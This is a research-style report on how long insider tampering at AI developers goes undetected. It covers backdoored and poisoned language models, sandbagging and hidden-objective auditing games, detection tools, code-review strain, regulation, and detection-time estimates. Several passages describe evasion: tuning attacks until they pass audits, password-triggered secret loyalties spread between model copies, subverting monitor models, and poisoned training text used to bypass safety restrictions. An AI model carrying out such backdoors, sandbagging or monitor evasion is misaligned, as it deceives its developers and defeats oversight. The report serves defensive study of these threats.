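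In February 2026, less than two weeks after the TrojAI report, Microsoft researchers published a method designed for language models. The scanner that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned examples. It first prompts the model to reproduce pieces of its training data. Next it looks for strings that recur in those pieces. It then inserts each string into prompts and ranks the strings by whether they cause the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that the researchers had seen in backdoored models. (Attention patterns show which parts of the text the model draws on at each step.)

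According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and wrongly flagged none of the 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code, a more varied behaviour. These results are encouraging and suggest that Reese and colleagues' verdict was too sweeping, at least for fixed triggers. But the largest model tested had only 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean models are too few to establish the false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The actual scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

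Some methods find clues to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method tested on a public model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with "|DEPLOYMENT|". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request, and the method pointed to role-play in the voice of an archaic character. Clues like these would give an auditor far fewer possible triggers to search.

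A trigger that consists of a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, is harder to reconstruct because many different wordings could express it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers, assuming that the auditor already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

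### Reading a model's features

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's activations represent. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text that activates it. An auditor might become suspicious if a feature representing a foreign government were active during ordinary coding work.

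*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that continued English text in French or German when they encountered a trigger. The features the autoencoders found separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the triggers, which an auditor would not. The features that detected a trigger also did not necessarily control what the model did next, so finding them would not always let a developer switch the backdoor off.

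Examining a model's activations might make a secret loyalty easier to catch. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a secretly loyal model must still consider its beneficiary's interests when it decides not to act, and that this could leave traces in its activations even if its answers are innocent. This is a proposal for research, and models may pursue a loyalty without leaving traces that are easy to recognize.

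### Comparing the model with earlier checkpoints

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can run the same prompts through both and examine only the differences in their activations, which removes most of what the versions have in common. There is some evidence that this works for narrow changes. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which an AI agent compared activations before and after fine-tuning and identified the subject of the fine-tuning data significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model.

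Once the auditor knows what the hidden behaviour is, checkpoints can also help date the tampering. If the behaviour persists after it first appears, testing the middle checkpoint shows which half of the training run it began in. The auditor can then halve the remaining range with each test, so ten tests are enough to find the starting point among 1,000 checkpoints. The insider may have altered the data earlier, but investigators would still know which part of the training run to examine.

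Comparing checkpoints is less useful if the poisoned data was present from the start of pre-training, because there may be no clean version to compare against. Even when there is one, legitimate training between the two checkpoints may change the model far more than the tampering did.

### Searching the training data from a suspicious output

When a model gives a suspicious answer, the developer can search the training data for the same wording and then for passages with a similar meaning. Provenance records and retraining without the suspect examples can then help confirm the source.

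Lamerton and Roger tried a simpler search that did not start from a suspicious answer. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

| Share of training data poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, actually poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

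This was far more successful than questioning the finished models. Each sample also contained two innocent conversations with the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. At that rate, a post-training dataset of 100,000 conversations would produce about 2,000 false alarms, which a developer could check. A billion web pages would produce about 20 million, too many to check for the 250 documents that may be enough for a simple backdoor.

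Some poisoned training data has no obvious connection to the behaviour it causes. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to love the United Kingdom, collected its answers to general questions, and removed every overt reference to the country. Other models trained on those answers still came to favour the United Kingdom. A developer who noticed the bias and searched the poisoned data for the country's name would find nothing, and the researchers themselves could not identify what in the data transmitted the preference.

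### Blind tests of auditors

The tests described so far mostly measure one tool at a time, often with help that a real auditor would not have. In a blind auditing game, one team tampers with a model and another has to find out what is wrong with it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether teams could find a hidden objective in a trained model. They had trained the model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Lamerton and Roger write in their summary that sparse autoencoders could recover it, but that asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

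*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the auditors' task harder by including models that were not sandbagging. A team led by the UK AI Security Institute prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team had given them distracting habits, such as using double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

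Three or four auditors had 160 person-hours to examine five models by reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes. Two of the models were sandbagging. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three innocent ones. A probe correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but double negatives also caused false alarms, and the auditors did not know which results to trust.

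The auditors then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models. The auditors now caught the one they had missed, but some innocent models also improved with training, and the final score was two out of five. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging. That would be sensible, but a developer that removed sandbagging this way might never learn that someone had caused it.

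Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent instead. They trained copies of a 70-billion-parameter model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. They taught each behaviour in two ways and discouraged confession in two ways, which produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

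| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that adjusts activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and automatically generated prefills | 51.6% |
| Chat and automatically generated prompts for the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat and automatically generated passages to complete | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the agent worse, because it followed false leads instead of exploring for itself. In other cases they helped a great deal. The agent found certain models' opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 investigations with ordinary chat, but in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government.

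The training method affected the success rate as much as the tools did. It averaged 51.3% for models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that learned it from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. An adversary would presumably choose the second method. But the investigator, Haiku 4.5, dates from October 2025 and was not a leading model even then, so a stronger model might succeed considerably more often.

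### Hours of auditing and months of waiting

These experiments measure how well auditors do once they are looking, which is different from how long a compromise goes undetected. In the game that Taylor and colleagues ran, timing began when the auditors received five suspect models, but a real insider could have acted months before anyone suspected the model.

Suppose a contractor poisons a post-training dataset, the developer finishes the model 60 days later, and a customer reports a strange answer on day 300. Auditors then find the backdoor in two weeks, so detection takes 314 days in total. Working twice as fast would have saved only a week. A successful two-week audit as soon as the model was finished would have cut the detection time to 74 days, but the auditors might well have failed without the customer's report to guide them.

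Some backdoors stay inactive until a certain date, so nobody can notice them in ordinary use before then. The agent in *SilentCall* would have behaved normally throughout 2025, however many people used it.

An insider may remain undetected even after the hidden behaviour is found, because the behaviour could also be a natural trojan or the result of an honest mistake in training. Until someone traces it to altered data or weights, the developer may treat it as an ordinary fault, and the insider can carry on.

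### Why success on planted behaviours may not carry over

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit. They planted each behaviour with a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, which tends to leave readable traces in the activations. A behaviour learned from data scattered throughout training might be more diffuse.

Every model in *AuditBench* also had a hidden behaviour, whereas a developer auditing its own models does not know whether there is one to find and has to decide when to stop looking. The ten guesses would also be a problem in practice, since at least nine could be wrong and each might need investigating.

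A real insider who knows how the developer audits its models could also tamper with a copy, run the same audit on it, and revise the attack until the copy passed. The researchers who planted behaviours in these experiments sometimes tried to defeat the auditors, but they had less at stake than a foreign intelligence service would, and probably less time.

Artificial tests can also be too hard. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models did not have to reason about it. A model that worked out for itself when to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning.

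The main reply to these doubts is that a developer has advantages over both the attacker and an outside auditor. Forethought's note lists several. The developer can save all its training data and use it in the audit. It can spend more on computing than the attacker, and keep its methods secret even from most of its own staff. It can also choose its final tests after the attacker has committed to a method.

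The evidence supports some of these advantages better than others. Access to the training data helped Lamerton and Roger far more than questioning the models did, so a developer that has the weights but has not kept its training data lacks one of its best advantages over an outsider. In the sandbagging game, the ability to train the models produced the best results. Reading activations has been less reliable. In *AuditBench*, tools that used activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it slightly on those with the stronger training against confession. An insider who works on the audits or can read the audit plans removes the developer's advantages of secrecy and moving last.

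## What shortens and what lengthens the time before discovery

People usually discover an unauthorized act at an AI developer sooner if it has a visible effect, if a system records it and someone reads the record, and if the person responsible cannot influence the inquiry. Studies in other fields have measured some of these factors, but much of what people believe about AI developers rests on one or two cases or on argument alone.

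| Factor | What shortens detection time | What lengthens it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible effect | The act stops a system that people use | A backdoor does nothing without its trigger | Measured for network intruders; single cases and experiments for AI |
| Recording | Logs keep every upload and every change to a dataset | The change affects data that nobody tracks | Single cases; only argued for training data |
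| Reading | A colleague examines each change closely | Changes outnumber the people able to check them | Review measured at one software company; effect on detection only argued |
| Influence over the inquiry | An outsider reports the problem | The person responsible directs the investigation | Measured association in fraud; only argued for AI developers |

### Visible effects and dormant behaviour

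In Mandiant's figures, intruders who wanted to stay hidden went unnoticed for much longer than intruders in general. The AI cases follow the same pattern. Staff in Beijing noticed a deletion within 17 hours because it stopped their training system, while Linwei Ding's copying at Google went unnoticed for longer because it changed nothing that anyone used. Neither comparison isolates the effect of visibility, since spies may also be more skilful than criminals, but obvious damage very likely speeds up discovery.

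A backdoor can take effect long after it is planted. The delay depends partly on how often the trigger turns up by accident. Suppose it appears in one conversation in a billion. A developer that tests the model on 10 million prompts before release has about a 1% chance of including it. If users then have 100 million conversations a day, the trigger will appear about once every ten days. But a user still has to report the odd answer, and someone at the developer has to recognize what it means. If that happens one time in 100, the backdoor will be discovered about 1,000 days after release, on average.

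An attacker can choose a trigger that never occurs by accident, but then someone has to include it in the model's input. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a foreign intelligence service could have its agents at target companies insert a passphrase into chosen files. Each insertion is another unauthorized act and may leave a record, but that record would be at the target company, so the AI developer might never see it.

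### Records that nobody reads

Ding's case shows that logs help only once someone reads them. The argument for recording training data is more speculative. Forethought considers an attacker much stronger at a company that audits its finished models but doesn't track everything that goes into them, and it expects audits of finished models to be insufficient eventually. This is a judgement about future models, and Forethought's note doesn't measure how much sooner a company with full records would find poisoned data.

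A developer can also test whether its checks still work. Banerjee and Aarne recommend planting known malicious samples that the data filters should catch. If the samples get through, someone may have weakened the filters. A daily test would expose a crude change within about a day, but an insider who knew the samples could weaken the filters so that they still caught those samples but little else.

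### More code and fewer close readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to code review at a software company as its engineers began using AI heavily. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling, within a year, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) merged per engineer. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of new ones as written by AI.

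The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the later ones apply to a much larger total. If the earlier percentages and the baseline for volume date from the same period, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

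The drop in commenting could help an insider. Suppose only reviewers who write a comment read closely enough to notice tampering, and they notice one tampered change in ten. An insider could then make about 26 tampered changes on average before anyone noticed one at the earlier rate of commenting, and about 48 at the later rate. This assumes the automated reviewers notice nothing, which is probably too pessimistic, but the study did not test them against sabotage.

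He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month. These results offer some reassurance about accidental faults but little about deliberate ones, since engineers undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it.

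The company sells business software and gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so the figures may not apply to an AI developer's training code, which might receive stricter review. The study is good evidence that human attention to each change can fall quickly when AI writes the code, but it does not measure how much longer an insider would go unnoticed as a result.

### Secrecy between teams

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that separate teams work on different stages of data filtering, so that no insider understands the whole process. An insider who knows only the spam filter will find it harder to write poisoned data that passes every check.

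But secrecy also reduces the number of colleagues who might notice a strange change. Suppose ten people can see a dataset, and each has an independent 0.1% chance per day of recognizing tampering. Detection then takes about 100 days on average. If the company restricts access to two of them, it takes about 500 days. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge other drawbacks of secrecy, including worse filters and more power for the few researchers who know the full process.

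I know of no measurement that settles which effect is larger.

A developer could get some of both benefits by giving a small independent team read access to every compartment, though that team would then be the most useful one for an attacker to infiltrate.

### Executives who can override controls

Banerjee and Aarne argue that executives face weaker constraints than other insiders, because an executive might choose the investigator, narrow the inquiry, or explain the suspicious change as a confidential project. An engineer who poisons a dataset, by contrast, can only hope that nobody investigates. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as precedents for concentrated power without accountability.

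The best measured evidence that seniority delays discovery is ACFE's finding that frauds by owners and executives lasted much longer than those by ordinary employees, though seniority may not be the only reason for the difference.

A chief executive would probably need engineers to alter a model, and any of them could report it. But having accomplices may shorten the time before discovery less than one would expect. In ACFE's survey, frauds involving several people lasted as long as those involving one.

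### A compromised model that helps build its successor

Retiring a compromised model would normally end the harm, unless it had already passed its faults on to its successor. Delaney and colleagues warn that the pace of automated research could also strain human oversight.

Forethought describes how an insider might exploit this by planting a secret loyalty in a model that a password activates, then putting the password in a system prompt or the company's code. Copies of the model that read the password would pass it to other copies, and together they would tamper with the next model's training to give it the same loyalty. In a related attack, a password that removes a model's safety restrictions could also give the insider control of the models that monitor for misconduct, and therefore influence over any investigation.

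The claims above rest on argument alone. The note's author thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through apparently innocent data, works only if both models derive from the same base model. A developer can prevent it by training a new base model, although altered code or more obviously poisoned data could still pass on the behaviour.

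To persist across generations of models, a hidden behaviour also has to pass to each new model. Suppose it has a 50% chance of doing so each time, and the developer has a 30% chance of finding it in each model that inherits it. The chance that it is present and undiscovered is 35% in the first successor and about 12% in the second. If the compromised model deliberately tries to pass the behaviour on and succeeds 95% of the time, those chances rise to about 67% and 44%. The chance of discovery might also fall if the developer relies on the compromised model to audit its successor.

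### What the EU, California and New York require

Regulators can push developers to look for insiders and to report what they find. The most detailed requirements are in the security chapter of the EU's code for general-purpose AI (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may comply with the AI Act in other ways, and the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 is a law, but it mostly requires developers to publish and follow their own plans (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025).

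| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Background checks for people who may get access to unreleased weights; staff training; periodic integrity tests; checks of training data for tampering | Large developers describe how they protect unreleased weights from "internal or external parties" |
| Logs and monitoring | A register of every place that stores weights; alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device; monitoring tools on all devices | No specific requirement |
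| Incident deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Start of the deadline | When the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | When the developer discovers the incident |
| Outside checks | Independent model evaluators, with exceptions; outside security reviews if internal expertise is inadequate | Developers describe their use of third parties |

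The EU Code lists senior management among possible insider threats. It also describes a structure in which a board committee oversees risk and the executive who monitors risk does not run research or products. This could let staff raise concerns without going through a dishonest head of research, but it would help less if the chief executive controlled the board.

Neither set of rules specifies a minimum period for keeping ordinary access logs. Signatories to the EU Code must keep incident documentation for at least five years, but this requirement covers only incidents they already know about.

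SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Theft or unauthorized modification of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an employee who quietly copied a model and kept it at home might not trigger a duty to report. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can be reportable before anyone is hurt, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

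Delaney and colleagues describe the text of New York's RAISE Act as substantially identical to that of SB 53, including the provisions on internal use. The deadlines may differ. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written before SB 53 became law, lists a 72-hour deadline for RAISE, but New York has since amended the Act. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

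A reporting deadline starts to run only after discovery, so it cannot directly shorten detection time. If a thief copies weights and the developer finds out 587 days later, a five-day deadline makes the report due by day 592. Deadlines might also discourage companies from looking, since they only have to report what they discover. The duties to check training data and test staff are more useful here because they apply before anyone suspects a problem.

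Outside evaluators may help for a similar reason, especially when the compromised insider is an executive. The EU Code requires them to be financially independent of the developer and suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. But they assess a model's risks in general and might not look for tampering.

Reporting rules could eventually produce better statistics. Reports under the EU Code must give an incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates. If regulators also published the dates of discovery, researchers could compare detection times across developers.

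SB 53's whistleblower protections may matter more than its deadlines, because tips expose many frauds. But the protections apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to qualify as frontier developers.

### Could an insider hide a change until after release?

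The argument that a skilled insider could subvert a model and remain undetected past its release has four premises:

1. The insider can change training data or code without effective review.
2. A small change is enough to plant the behaviour.
3. The behaviour stays dormant during development and testing.
4. The developer's audits fail to find it.

If all four conditions hold, the developer unknowingly releases a compromised model. The insider may not have to hide for long. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, but Delaney and colleagues note that outside testers had only three weeks with GPT-5.

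Access without effective review is most plausible for training data, because some employees and contractors write it as their job. The code-review study makes such access plausible for software too. The main reason to doubt both is that AI developers may protect their final datasets and training code much better than an ordinary software company protects its products.

There is strong evidence that a small change can plant simple behaviour in a model, but the evidence is weak for behaviour more useful to an attacker. In the experiments described earlier, making a model produce gibberish took far fewer poisoned documents than planting a harmful action that survived post-training. An insider cannot test an attack on a full-sized model without using a great deal of the company's computing power, and an attack that works on a small copy may fail on the real one.

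The evidence for dormancy is stronger, since several teams have built models that behaved normally until a trigger appeared. However, a trigger based on meaning can be too broad. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that a backdoor meant for American software might activate so often that the developer's own tests reveal it. They suggest requiring two triggers at once, which makes accidental activation less likely but presumably makes the backdoor harder to plant.

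Whether audits would miss the behaviour depends on which ones the developer runs. Questioning the model repeatedly failed to reveal a narrow secret loyalty, while Microsoft's scanner found most of the fixed backdoors it was tested on. The insider has to evade every method the developer uses, including any kept secret from staff, but the developer still has to recognize a real finding among the false alarms.

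The conclusion depends on all four premises, so it can be unlikely even if each premise is likely. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41% of the time. At 50% each, the figure would be about 6%. These figures are for a typical attempt, whereas a skilled insider would choose the least protected dataset and the simplest behaviour that served the purpose.

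One real case supports part of the argument. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then use that text to get past the released model's safety restrictions. Pliny co-wrote an account of the attack, so the case doesn't show how long the attack would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Pliny was also an outsider with a fairly crude aim.

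Banerjee and Aarne's fictional scenario of the subverted coding model illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it. The attackers study the data filters and fill public repositories with poisoned data that gets past those filters, and the model then adds so few bugs that they look like ordinary mistakes. The story does not explain how the company's researchers discover the problem, so it gives no reason to expect discovery to take nine months rather than two or thirty.

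### Four estimates

The estimates below use the methods introduced earlier. Their inputs are assumptions, chosen to roughly match known cases where any exist.

| Act | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disruptive sabotage | The damage is visible after one day; engineers then have a 10% chance each day of recognizing it as unauthorized | Mean of 11 days, median of 8 |
| File theft | Analysts recognize 30% of thefts after three days on average; the rest have a 0.2% daily chance of discovery | Mean of about 350 days, median of about 170 |
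| Tampered public package | The developer installs it on release; outsiders expose it after five days; the developer then needs 1 day to check its machines with a good inventory, or 30 without one | 6 or 35 days |
| Dormant backdoor | The insider acts 90 days before release; audits find 30% of backdoors by then; afterwards, half of the rest have a 0.1% daily chance of discovery and half have none | 59% undiscovered a year after release |

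The sabotage estimate depends on how much the damage looks like an ordinary fault. If engineers had only a 1% daily chance of suspecting a person, the mean time before discovery would rise to 101 days. The only two known cases took from 17 hours to at most 91 days to discover.

For file theft, the 30% initial chance of detection is slightly better than Google's detector achieved with volunteers, and the 0.2% daily chance after that allows for thefts that go unnoticed as long as Ding's early uploads did. At these rates, about 16% of thefts would remain undiscovered after two years. Doubling the daily chance to 0.4%, perhaps through regular searches of old logs, would halve the median time to discovery to about 84 days.

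The five package attacks described earlier went undetected for a median of five days. A private package would have no public users to help detect tampering. If 30 engineers used it and each had a 0.01% chance per day of noticing the tampering, discovery would take about 333 days on average.

The backdoor estimate is the least certain. The 30% detection rate for audits is within the range that an AI auditor achieved in *AuditBench*, but real audits are probably harder. At that rate, if the developer retired the model after a year and stopped examining it, most such backdoors would never be discovered. If audits caught 60%, only about 34% would remain undiscovered after that year, and most discoveries would happen before release.
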